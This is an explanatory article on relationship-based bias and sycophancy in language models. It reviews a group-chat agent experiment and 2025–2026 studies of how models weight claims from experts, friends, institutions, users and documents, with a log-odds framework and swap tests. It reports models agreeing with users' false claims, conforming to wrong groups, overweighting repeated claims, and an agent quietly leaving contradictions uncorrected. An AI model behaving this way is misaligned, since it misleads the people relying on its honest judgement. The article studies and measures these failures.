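# Relationship-based bias in how language models treat conflicting claims

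## What is relationship-based bias, and where was it reported?

Relationship-based bias is the tendency of a language model to treat a person's claim or conduct more favourably because of a relationship, when the evidence is the same. A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next; ChatGPT and Claude both run on one. Language models often receive conflicting accounts, such as when two flatmates describe the same quarrel differently, or when a person claims to have been at home but a door sensor recorded an empty house. The model's answer depends on how much weight it gives each account, and the worry is that it gives more weight to a friend's account than it would to the same account from a stranger. Most of the research on this dates from 2025 and 2026. The experiments usually vary a speaker's expertise, or whether the speaker is the person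 using the model, and few vary friendship or family ties directly.

### The group-chat experiment

One claimed observation of the bias comes from an informal experiment on the Gelembjuk blog. The post, *Can LLMs Experience Cognitive Dissonance?*, is undated but follows one from February 2026. Its author had an agent, a large language model (LLM) with standing instructions and some freedom to act, hold separate private conversations with different people. In each of five scenarios, person A confides something to the agent, and person B later asks about it while A is away. The agent has a record of both conversations and must reply. The scenarios were a surprise party, workplace gossip, a person whose story changes, a "biased friend" for whom loyalty and truth conflict, and two rivals for one promotion.

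In the changing-stories scenario, Emma told the agent privately that she was interviewing for another job, then told the group that she was ill. The agent neither corrected her nor backed her up, even under pressure. From this and the other runs, the author concludes that the agent spotted contradictions at once but seldom raised them, and that it treated each account as true within its own conversation instead of merging them into one story. The author also reports a "subtle relationship bias", in which the agent made excuses for "friends" and treated information from trusted sources differently from information from strangers or sensors.

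The post offers little evidence for such a large claim. It gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether the agent excused a friend in nine runs out of ten or in one. It also has no controls, such as the same conversation without the friendship. None of the five scenarios includes a conflict between a person's claim and a sensor reading. Sensors appear only in a hypothetical about a home robot, whose camera shows someone at home after that person told others they would be away. The author predicts that the robot would apply social reasoning to the mismatch. This is an extrapolation, about a kind of conflict that other researchers have measured. The agent's silence about Emma is also hard to interpret. The author says the agent had to both respect privacy and be truthful, so it may have kept quiet simply to protect a confidence. Its silence doesn't show what odds it would have given on Emma's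 illness if someone entitled to know had asked.

The author also scripted the friendship. *AI Group Chat Agent*, an earlier post in the series, describes the tool. The author writes a file with the group's members, their messages and instructions for the agent. An OpenAI model reads each message, writes out some private reasoning, and then either calls a "say" tool to speak or stays silent. In the "biased friend" scenario, the agent is best friends with Jordan, who keeps missing deadlines. The agent knows of personal troubles that explain this, and has to defend Jordan to the others without revealing them. Because that knowledge would justify defending even a stranger, the scenario can't show whether the agent speaks up out of loyalty or because of what it knows.

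The author reports that without specific instructions, the agent tried to be fair and considerate to everyone. It showed strong favouritism when the author asked for it, protecting the favoured person even when that person was clearly wrong. Similarly, in the earlier post, an agent told to enjoy debate agreed with everybody and started to argue only after the author gave it a specific position to defend. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a model can act as a biased friend when asked, but the author did not test whether a model becomes biased merely because a prompt describes someone as a friend.

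### What a "friend" is to a language model

A language model's answer depends on its parameters and its context. The parameters are the billions of numbers set during training, which hold whatever the model has learned about the world. The context is all the text the model has when it answers, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the output of any tools. Sensor readings and descriptions of relationships typically both reach the model as text in its context. For example, the context might include "You are Jordan's best friend" and "the door sensor recorded no entry after 6 p.m.", but the model has no independent access to Jordan or to the door.

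*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) uses the term in-context updating for cases where such a sentence changes the answer the model would otherwise have given. People usually want this, because a model that ignored its context could not take a correction.

Post-training partly determines how strongly a given sentence affects a model's answer. Pre-training, the first phase, produces a program that continues text. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant, in part on human judgements about which answers are better. Shapira and colleagues recount earlier research which found that people rate answers higher when the answers affirm them, so post-training can reward agreement with a user who is wrong. The user is the person whose messages the model is answering. Someone whose claim reaches the model in another way, through a forwarded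 email or the user's retelling, is a third party. The blog's author adds a simpler possible source of partiality. The training text contains many examples of people handling divided loyalties, and a model may reproduce what they do.

Experiments differ in whose relationship they vary, and a result for one arrangement is weak evidence for the same result in another. In the group chat, the friendship was between the model and a speaker. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "My friend thinks the answer is (X)" to exam questions. There the friend is the user's, and the model has no relationship with anyone. They also replaced "my friend" with "a professor", which indicates status but no personal relationship.

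### Four behaviours that look alike

A model that trusts a doctor over a passer-by about a rash is weighting claims by reliability, and nobody should want to train that away. Shapira and colleagues want a useful model to give a claim more weight when its source is credible and its evidence is strong, and less when it conflicts with what the model has already learned. They also argue for judging the update by the support available at the time, since a credible source can be wrong and a guess can turn out right. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring flattery in models, warns that the prompts researchers write to elicit flattery may contain valid evidence, in which case changing the answer may be rational.

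Sycophancy is agreement with the user's beliefs or interests beyond what the evidence supports. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) applies the label only when the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a flattering self-description, the answer shifts toward that cue, and the shift compromises independent judgement or proper correction. Warmth alone doesn't qualify, and neither does agreement with a user who happens to be right. For factual questions, Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as giving the user's unsupported assertion too much weight. Sycophancy in this sense closely resembles relationship-based bias, except that the claim gets extra weight because it comes from the user rather than from a friend.

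Sycophancy also covers other behaviors. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a test called ELEPHANT that scores models on validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing of a situation, and siding with the user in a moral conflict. Evidence about one kind of sycophancy may not apply to another. Shapira and colleagues found that removing a tiny set of parameters from two small models reduced their agreement with users' factual errors, but found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism causes inflated praise or social validation.

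Side-taking is narrower than sycophancy. It means favouring one party to a dispute because that party is the user, whereas a model can be sycophantic without any dispute, for example by praising a user's bad poem. ELEPHANT's moral item comes close to side-taking, since it covers models that affirm whichever side the user is on. Suppose a parent asks whether it was wrong to go out with colleagues without first making dinner for a teenager at home, and the model reassures the parent. If the teenager asked about the same evening and the model reassured them too, the two answers could not both rest on the merits of the dispute.

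Leniency means judging or reporting the same wrongdoing less severely when the wrongdoer is someone close, even if the facts are entirely clear. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) studies it with a whistleblower's dilemma, a short scenario in which the researchers vary the severity of the crime and the closeness of the relationship, then ask for a yes or no with a brief reason. A model could be lenient toward a brother in such a case while being completely accurate about what he did. The blog post conflates leniency with bias in belief, though a model could easily show one without the other. Making excuses for friends may be leniency, while giving trusted sources a different weight from sensors concerns belief.

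### What each source should count for

Judging whether a weight is excessive requires some idea of the right weight, which probability theory supplies for simple cases. The natural unit is log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.386. At 20%, the log-odds are −1.386.

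Now let a source be right with probability *r*. If the claim is true, the source affirms it with probability *r*; if the claim is false, the source affirms it with probability 1 − *r*. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two numbers, *r*/(1 − *r*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so that several sources combine like this:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + the sum of the signed weights, where each weight is ln(*r*/(1 − *r*))

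The prior odds are the odds before any source has affirmed or denied the claim. The sign is plus for a source that affirms the claim and minus for one that denies it. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because its claims are evidence for the opposite.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits the weights to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that a vote using them is the best possible decision rule when the voters are independent and their competence is known. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) calls this the log-odds rule, and *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives a proof for questions with two possible answers.

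The rule in this form assumes that the sources err independently, meaning that, given the truth, one source's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. It also assumes that each source is equally reliable in both directions. A sensor, for example, must be as likely to miss a person who is at home as to register someone in an empty house.

Suppose Ana says she was home last night, but Ben says she was not, and a door sensor's log also indicates that she was out. Ana and Ben are each right 80% of the time, which gives each a weight of ln 4, or 1.386. The sensor is right 95% of the time, which gives it a weight of ln 19, or 2.944. Ana's and Ben's claims cancel out, leaving only the sensor's weight, so with even prior odds the probability that Ana was home is 5%. The other rows of the table show the results when the model favours Ana because she is a friend, or discounts the sensor, with the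 same reliabilities.

| Case | Ana: home | Ben: not home | Sensor: not home | Total log-odds | Probability that Ana was home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights match reliability | +1.386 | −1.386 | −2.944 | −2.944 | 5% |
| Double weight for Ana | +2.773 | −1.386 | −2.944 | −1.558 | 17% |
| Sensor at 30% of its weight | +1.386 | −1.386 | −0.883 | −0.883 | 29% |
| Both changes | +2.773 | −1.386 | −0.883 | +0.503 | 62% |

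Doubling the weight given to Ana means treating a person who is right 80% of the time as if she were right 94% of the time. Cutting the sensor's weight to 30% means treating a sensor that is 95% accurate as if it were 71% accurate. Neither change alone reverses the conclusion that she was probably out, but the two together do.

Relationship-based bias in belief can then be defined precisely as a change in the weight given to a source because of a relationship, while the source's reliability stays the same. If the friendship comes with information about reliability, for example that Ana has never misled the household, then her reliability is higher than 80% and giving her more weight is correct. Philosophers also dispute whether friendship by itself can justify believing someone. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging whether an update is warranted, which doesn't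 require a model to run the calculation internally. They also cite earlier findings that models' answers often depart from the rule.

Real cases tend to violate the two assumptions, and correct reasoning can then look exactly like favouritism. If Ben only knows what he read in the sensor's app, his report adds nothing to the sensor's, and a careful reasoner drops it. That leaves 1.386 − 2.944 = −1.558, or 17%, the same figure as when Ana got double weight for being a friend. If the sensor is right 95% of the time about an empty house but fails to register 40% of the people who are in, its "not home" reading is worth ln(0.95/0.40), about 0.87, so it is correct to cut the reading to roughly 30% of its nominal weight.

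Second-hand evidence loses weight too. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, work out by how much, for a game in which someone draws a coloured chip from one of two urns and reports its colour to a model. If a chip points to the right urn with probability *p*, and the reporter is truthful with probability *q*, the report is worth

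ln { [(1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1)] / [*p* − *q*(2*p* − 1)] }

If a reporter is truthful with probability *q*, and *q* is above 1/2, the weight of his report never exceeds ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), however good the clue. Suppose Ben inferred Ana's absence from a dark window, a clue that is right four times in five, and he reports what he saw truthfully four times in five. The weight of his report then falls from 1.386 to about 0.75.

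### The swap test

A single answer of 17% can come from favouritism or from sound reasoning about Ben, so exposing the bias requires comparing two answers. A swap test runs the same prompt twice and switches only who is described as the friend and who as the stranger. Ana is the friend in the first run and Ben in the second.

If friendship adds an amount *b* to the friend's weight, the log-odds that Ana was home are *c* + *b* in the first run and *c* − *b* in the second, where *c* covers everything else in the case (the prior odds, the sensor, and the ordinary weights of Ana and Ben). The difference is 2*b*, which doesn't depend on *c*. With the numbers above, the model puts the probability that Ana was home at 17% when she is the friend and 1.3% when Ben is. A model without the bias gives 5% both times. The tester doesn't need to know how good the sensor is or whether Ben copied from it,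 because an error about either shifts the log-odds equally in both runs. A general discount on sensors also affects both runs equally, so this swap can't detect it. Detecting it requires a different pair of prompts that attribute the same report, with the same stated reliability, to a device in one and a person in the other.

Researchers can give a model the same case again with one detail changed. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, point out that this isn't possible with people. Nobody can put the same manager through the same hiring decision twice, once without knowing the applicant's sex, so bias in a single human decision is close to unprovable. They tested models on 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as loans and promotions, each in eight versions that differed only in race and gender, plus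 a version that mentioned neither. Including race and gender moved the answers of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, by an average of 3.85 units of log-odds in either direction. Ana's whole testimony, by comparison, was worth 1.386. A shift in one case doesn't establish a consistent preference, so they tested for one with a regression across the full set of scenarios.

How a tester measures the answer matters as much as the prompts. At both 17% and 1.3%, the model's verdict is that Ana was out, so a tester who only counts changed verdicts would miss the difference. Christian and Mazor therefore compare the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no". Guo and colleagues ran each question up to 500 times with and without the hint and computed the shift in log-odds from how often each answer came up. For numerical questions, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures how far the model's estimate moves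 from the average of the other sources toward the source under study. If the others average 100, the source under study says 140 and the model answers 130, the score is 0.75. This score is one measure of credibility weight, meaning how far one source's claim moves the model's answer.

Researchers already use several kinds of swaps. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a common design in sycophancy studies that holds the task fixed and varies the user's stance. Shapira and colleagues had the user and an outside source back two different wrong answers, then reran the prompt with the answers exchanged so that a more plausible error wouldn't favor either side. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) credited the same wrong answer to a "verified source" or to the user. Their comparison is less controlled than swapping only the names, because the user's version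 also includes a claim of expertise and the words "pretty sure". To guard against this, they repeated the test with other wordings for part of their work.

A test that changes only the source of a statement can still mislead if it uses only one kind of text. In an experiment reported in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), models rated the credibility of obscure, profound-sounding statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. The spiritual leader scored higher in ten of twelve combinations of model and format. When the statements used the vocabulary of physics, the scientist scored higher, mainly because the spiritual leader's ratings fell. Someone who tested only the original statements would have concluded that the models generally favor spiritual leaders.

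The comparison label also has to be chosen carefully. Arnold and colleagues found that models disregarded a reporter's claim more often when the prompt described the reporter in any way, even as left-handed, than when it gave no description. An experiment that compares "my friend Ana" with "Ana" could therefore pick up the effect of adding any description. Comparing "my friend" with "my neighbour" is fairer, provided that nothing in the prompt makes the neighbour better placed to know.

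The group-chat experiment would be easy to convert into a test of relationship-based bias. Both runs would keep Jordan's missed deadlines and the private troubles behind them, and the agent would have the same knowledge in each. The only difference would be whether the agent's best friend is Jordan or one of the critics. The code and scenarios are on GitHub.

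## Do models believe experts, friends and official bodies differently?

Language models move much further toward an answer when the prompt attributes it to experts rather than friends. In the one experiment that compared them directly, models gave friends' answers about as much weight as answers from other AI models, and sometimes less. Models favor claims from government offices and newspapers over those from private individuals, but stating an individual's claim twice in the prompt can reverse this preference.

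### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets. BoolQ questions are about a short passage included in the prompt, StrategyQA questions require several unstated steps of reasoning, and ETHICS questions call for moral verdicts on short scenarios. The models were Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1, none of which is a leading model as of late 2026.

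After the question, the prompt reported how others had answered, in sentences such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." These others were friends, experts or other LLMs, in groups of one, three, five or nine whose members always agreed. For each item, the group's answer was randomly set to be right or wrong with equal probability. Experts were therefore no more accurate than friends in this experiment, and a model could have ignored both without losing accuracy.

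Bajaj and Tiganj call it harmful conformity when a model gives the same answer as a group that is wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, this includes mistakes the model would have made without any advice. The table therefore also gives the models' error rates when the prompt mentioned no group.

| Dataset | Wrong with no advice (range over four models) | Wrong after nine wrong experts | Wrong after nine wrong LLMs |
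|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 10–12% | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| StrategyQA | 4–11% | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| ETHICS | 13–38% | 63.9% | 38.7% |

On BoolQ, wrong answers attributed to nine LLMs raised the models' error rate by only about five percentage points, while wrong answers attributed to nine experts raised it by about 25. The prompt always included the passage that the question was about.

Labeling the sources as friends had almost exactly the same effect as labeling them as other LLMs. With nine sources, the rate of harmful conformity was between 2 percentage points lower and 1 point higher for friends than for LLMs, depending on the dataset. In a regression over all group sizes, the expert label multiplied the odds of matching the group's answer by about 2.7 compared with the LLM label. The friend label multiplied them by 1.07, which is indistinguishable from no effect, and the standard error makes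 a factor above about 1.2 unlikely.

For Llama on BoolQ, the researchers could also measure the probabilities behind the answers, which is a finer measure than the answers alone. Nine experts who gave the wrong answer moved Llama's log-odds toward it by 7.97 on average, compared with 3.70 for nine LLMs and 2.31 for nine friends.

In the second experiment, one person and one LLM gave opposite yes-or-no answers. Each item appeared twice, once with the person right and once with the LLM right, so about half of the model's changed answers would move to the person's side if the source made no difference. When the person was an expert, 91% of the changed answers on BoolQ moved to the expert's side, as did 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS. When the person was a friend, the figures were 40%, 38% and 28%.

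These percentages describe only the answers that changed, and few did. On BoolQ, models changed 7.1% of their answers (about 171 of 2,400) when an expert was involved and 4.1% (about 98) when a friend was. The preference for the LLM over the friend is statistically borderline on BoolQ but clearer on the other two datasets.

Llama's log-odds barely moved when the friend was wrong (0.09 toward the friend), but moved 2.48 away from the friend when the friend was right. Any disagreement might lower a model's confidence in the answer it already held, which would push these two numbers in opposite directions. Averaging them cancels that effect, much as a swap test does, and leaves a shift of about 1.2 toward the anonymous LLM, or roughly a threefold advantage in odds over the friend.

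### Whose friends were they?

The user writes "I asked" in these prompts, so the friends are the user's, and the model has never dealt with them. The experiment therefore tests whether a model gives more credence to people close to the user, and on these questions the four models did not. It can't show whether a model would favour a friend of its own, as the group-chat agent did when its instructions made it Jordan's best friend.

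The questions also gave friendship little chance to matter. One BoolQ item asks whether the Central Bank of India is a nationalised bank, which being someone's friend doesn't help to answer. Bajaj and Tiganj asked nothing that a friend would be better placed than an expert to answer, such as where Ana was last night. The friends also gave no reasons and had no track record. A model that gives friends little weight on banking might still give them a lot of weight on a flatmate's whereabouts.

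### Official bodies and private individuals

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) compared institutions with individuals as sources. It tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. Each prompt contained two tables that described the same fictional entity, such as a person, building or event, but disagreed on one detail. In one example, the tables gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and 14 August 1987. Because she is fictional, the models could not have learned her birthday in training.

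The sources were fictional too: government agencies such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, local newspapers, named private people, and social media users with handles like @AthleticStub3286. The researchers first measured the probability that a model would choose table A's answer when neither table had a source. They then added the sources and measured it again:

source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

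The subtraction removes any bias the model has towards the answer itself. Many models are also biased towards the table that comes first, or towards the one that comes second, so each of the 7,440 pairs appeared in both orders.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution (governments and newspapers) to both kinds of individual (private people and social media users). The combined ranking put governments first and newspapers second. Each model's preferences were also consistent, so a model that preferred governments to newspapers and newspapers to people also preferred governments to people. The overall ranking stayed the same when the instructions or the answer symbols changed.

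Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so models weren't simply favouring bigger numbers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. Bajaj and Tiganj's study, by contrast, found a large effect for "domain experts". This difference would make sense if models give weight to expertise only where it is relevant, since a professor has no special knowledge of Sarah Kim's birthday, but neither study tested this.

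Schuster and colleagues also let models answer "Can't be answered", a reasonable reply to two equally plausible tables. 11 of the 13 models still produced the same ranking, so forcing a choice did not create it. Most hardly used the new option. With no sources named, eight of them gave it a probability below 10%.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is a less reliable test. The researchers asked the same models questions such as "Who do you consider more trustworthy?" for 15 pairs of source types. In 139 of the 195 combinations of model and pair, the model stated the same preference it had shown in its behaviour, but more strongly. In 38, it stated the opposite of the preference it had shown when choosing between tables.

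### Isn't it sensible to prefer experts?

One could object that these results don't reveal a bias, since a civil registry really is a better source for a birth date than a stranger's social media account, and experts usually know more about their field than the user's friends do. The log-odds rule strengthens this objection. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, which is a log-odds of 2.20, and nine experts disagree with it. If each expert is right 80% of the time and they err independently, their combined weight is 9 × 1.386, or about 12.5. An ideal reasoner who accepted these assumptions would side with the experts almost every time, and would have a much worse harmful-conformity score than the models did.

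Llama's shift is also modest by this standard. A shift of 7.97 after hearing from nine independent experts is what the rule gives if each expert is right about 71% of the time, which few people would consider too high for a domain expert. The corresponding figure is 60% for the other LLMs and 56% for the friends.

Bajaj and Tiganj randomized the sources' answers so that every source was right half the time, which establishes that the label caused the difference. If the experts had been right more often than the friends, models might have agreed with them more simply because both had reached the correct answer. But the models could not have inferred that the sources were equally reliable, since each prompt stood alone and none gave feedback. Given that, relying on the ordinary meaning of "expert" was not a mistake. Bajaj and Tiganj acknowledge that they measured sensitivity to labels, and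 that studying sources with a stable, learnable reliability would need a different design.

The design also makes deference look more harmful than it would usually be. The models already answered about nine in ten BoolQ questions correctly, so good advice could correct only the remaining tenth, while bad advice could make any of the other answers wrong. The experiment included as much bad advice as good. If the experts were right 95% of the time, the same deference might raise accuracy.

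A fairer test tells the model how reliable the source is and compares its response with what Bayes' rule prescribes. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) does this with questions about latitude and advice from another LLM whose accuracy is stated. Guo and colleagues tried nine stated accuracies, from 0% to 100%, on questions with four options. If a source is right with probability *r* and its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, its hint should shift the log-odds of the suggested answer by ln(3*r*/(1 − *r*)). This is −1.85 for a source that is right 5% of the time, so a model that accepted the stated accuracy would move away from the hint. At 95% it is 4.04, an increase of 5.89. The measured shift rose by only 1.46 in Qwen, about a quarter of that increase, and by 0.40 in Gemma, less than a tenth.

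This finding weakens the argument that models favour experts because they estimate that experts are accurate. If that were the reason, an explicit statement of accuracy should move them at least as much as a job title does. The finding fits better with one of Bajaj and Tiganj's explanations, that models have learned, as a rule of thumb, to treat the word "expert" as strong evidence. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and the task were different.

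Models seem to give an endorsement more weight the more expert its source is. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave models mathematical, legal and medical questions, with endorsements of an answer attributed to people at four levels of expertise. Across 11 models, wrong endorsements hurt performance more when the endorser was more expert, and also made the models more confident in the wrong answer. The researchers located this effect inside a model and steered the model away from it, which improved its performance when an expert was wrong. The same steering would do harm if it made the model ignore experts who were right.

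Knowing how reliable a source is isn't enough to decide when to defer to it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same source can help a model on questions where the model is weak and hurt it where the model is strong. A policy that considered only the source was not the best for any of the nine models tested. A source's credibility also depends on the topic. Schuster and colleagues decline to say how models should rank sources, and cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

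### Saying it twice

A preference for repeated claims is much harder to defend. Under the log-odds rule, repeating a claim adds weight only if the repetition comes from a second, independent witness. Schuster and colleagues separated repetition from independent support by having one government table conflict with social media users' claims in three ways.

When two users each had their own copy of the same table, every model preferred the users to the government, and the average preference shifted toward the users by 33.9 percentage points. When both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still preferred the government. When one user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30.0 points and every model preferred the repeated table. Repeating the table therefore had a much larger effect than adding a second user.

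Someone close to the user is likely to come up more often in a long conversation, and so are that person's claims. A model could therefore favour a friend's account because the text repeats it, even if the relationship has no effect. Experiments that isolate the effect of the relationship have to keep the number of mentions equal.

Psychologists call a similar pattern in people the illusory truth effect. *CogBias* (2026) cites a review of 61 studies in which repetition raised people's belief in a statement by about half a standard deviation, and notes that this happens even with statements people know to be false. In 2023, Griffin and colleagues found a version of the effect in a language model, which rated repeated statements higher for truth but not for interest or importance. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) cautions that this may not hold for newer models, and its subtitle calls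 the repetition effects "model-dependent".

Schuster and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was an instruction to assess the sources' credibility and not be influenced by simple repetition. It weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model went back to its original ranking. For the second, they retrained Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to respond to a prompt with a repeated table as it would to the same prompt without the repetition. The original model, T, acts as a teacher for an adjustable copy, S, which learns by minimising

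loss = λ · D(T(plain), S(plain)) + (1 − λ) · D(T(plain), S(repeated))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the copy's answer probabilities depart from the teacher's. The first term preserves the original source preferences, and the second penalises the copy when repetition changes its answer. The researchers set λ to 0.2, which gives most of the weight to the second term.

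They trained the copy on newspapers and private people, then tested it on governments and social media users. Retraining, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences. For governments against tables with no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, while the preference for governments fell from 29.6 to 21.5. This is a good result, but only for one small model on one kind of table, where deleting the duplicates would have worked as well. The method also preserves the model's original ranking of sources, including any unjustified part.

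### Moral views, distance and allies

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. One dilemma was whether a young adult or a middle-aged parent of three should get a scarce hospital bed. Since these dilemmas have no correct answer, Wang and Koch measured how far the models moved from their initial views.

The researchers took a position that the model had not favoured and presented it as a previous answer from the model, the user or another AI. The table shows how often the model then gave that position a higher probability than its original choice.

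| Model | "Your" answer | The user's | Another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |

No model followed the user more often than it followed its own supposed answer. Models usually followed the user more often than another AI, but Qwen-3.7-Max followed the two about equally. The effect of the source is much smaller in most of the newer models. If expert labels have lost influence in the same way, Bajaj and Tiganj's figures overstate the labels' effect on current models. Wang and Koch did not test experts or friends, so this remains a guess.

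Newer models responded far more to anything resembling an instruction. GPT-5.4 adopted the planted position in 7% of trials when the prompt said that some people had suggested it might be reasonable, and in 85% when the prompt told the model to consider the position and evaluate it carefully.

The models' responses depended on how close a view was to their own, as well as on its source. When Wang and Koch presented a short argument for a position up to two points away from the model's own, GPT-4o closed 31% of the gap on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed 46%. When the position was at least four points away, they closed 7% and 12%. Most of the other models showed a similar decline, though DeepSeek-V3.2 moved further for distant views. A model can therefore seem to trust one speaker more than another because that speaker's opinions are closer to its own, which is another reason to swap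 the names and keep the text fixed. The pattern didn't hold consistently for factual questions, but the researchers tested only 17.

Finally, they placed seven of the models in a discussion with three other agents. When all three disagreed with the model, the five more capable models lost majority confidence in their initial choice in 42% of trials, and the two less capable ones did so in 92%. When one of the three agreed with the model, the rates were 7% and 69%. The three agents were copies of the same model, arguing for positions the researchers had assigned. Their arguments might have been worth considering, but their agreement was no more informative than that of the nine experts in Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts.

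## When the user contradicts another source, whom does the model follow, and why?

When a prompt presents a source as credible, recent models usually follow that source over the user, but they follow the user more often than a third party with no stated credentials. Earlier research on systems that look up documents seemed to show, by contrast, that models favour the user over retrieved text. The wording of the claims probably explains part of the disagreement, but nobody has run the conflicting designs on the same models. All of these experiments study the user's relationship to the model, and none compares a friend with a stranger.

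### Results that seem to disagree

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's context. Sometimes these passages contradict what the user has written. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, tested six widely used models on such conflicts and found that they tended to favour the user's information even when it was false. They called this tendency "authority bias". Confusingly, Kumar and Chopra use the same term for deference to supposedly verified sources, which most of the models they tested trusted more than the user.

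Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, found that most models rely more on documents. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics. Each question appeared in 13 versions. One contained no claim, four contained a single right or wrong claim from either the user or a document, and eight contained a claim from each, in both orders. A regression then separated the influences on the model's answer:

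log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + effect of the model's own knowledge + effect of the user's claim + effect of the document's claim

To compare the two outside sources, the researchers used the effects of correct claims:

user–document ratio = exp(effect of a correct user claim − effect of a correct document claim)

A ratio below 1 means that the document counts for more than the user. On the everyday questions, a correct claim from the user multiplied GPT-4o's odds of answering correctly by 7.88, and one from a document multiplied them by 10.53, so the ratio is 0.75. The ratio was below 1 in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset. The average was 0.895, a difference of 0.11 in log-odds, which is a mild preference for the document, although individual ratios ranged from 0.43 to 1.55.

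*User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (2025) presents a benchmark that compares how much weight models give to the user's messages and to their own earlier messages. Training on human preferences increased the weight of the user's messages, while training on written-out reasoning reduced it. Li, Chu and colleagues found that post-training moved models away from the user and toward documents, which seems to contradict the finding about preference training. The average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama family and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3.

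### Why the results differ

The two findings about training are compatible because they compare the user with different things. Post-training can increase the user's influence on a model while increasing the influence of documents by more. On the everyday questions, post-training raised Llama 3 8B's multiplier for a correct user claim from 10.0 to 12.5 and its multiplier for a document from 7.8 to 11.4, while the model's own knowledge lost influence. In the 70B version, however, both outside sources lost influence. The findings about reasoning agree more directly. Li, Chu and colleagues measured an average ratio of 0.80 when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, compared with 0.89 when they did not.

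The conflict between the two studies of documents is harder to resolve, but one likely factor is how much text accompanies each claim. The average ratio was about 0.85 on both datasets when the claims were bare answers. It rose to 0.97 and 0.99 when the researchers used fuller claims that fitted the context of the question, so the models hardly distinguished the user from the document. The user in Li, Guo and colleagues' tests apparently supplied passages instead of bare answers, since their proposed remedy finds conflicting sentences and rates the credibility of whole paragraphs. If so, the fuller text would remove the document's advantage, though it wouldn't by itself give the user one.

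How the source is presented also matters. Kumar and Chopra put a false answer from a "verified source" either in a short note beside the question or in a block of retrieved text. Qwen3.5 gave the wrong answer 85% of the time with the note and 41% with the retrieved text. Error rates for the other three models they tested this way were 19 to 33 percentage points lower with the retrieved text. Wording also affected Gemma-4, whose error rate was about 13% with a hedged suggestion and 67% with the "verified source". An ordinary retrieved passage, with nothing to vouch for it, may therefore influence models much less than the sources in studies where models follow the source over the user.

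Differences in measurement explain less. The user–document ratio covers correct claims, while Li, Guo and colleagues focus on users' false claims. But the 27 models also resisted false claims from users better than false claims from documents. In one comparison, they kept a correct answer 41% of the time when the user contradicted it and 31% when a document did. The choice of models could matter more. Fifteen of the 54 combinations showed no preference for documents, so a sample of six models could happen to favor users.

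### One false claim from many sources

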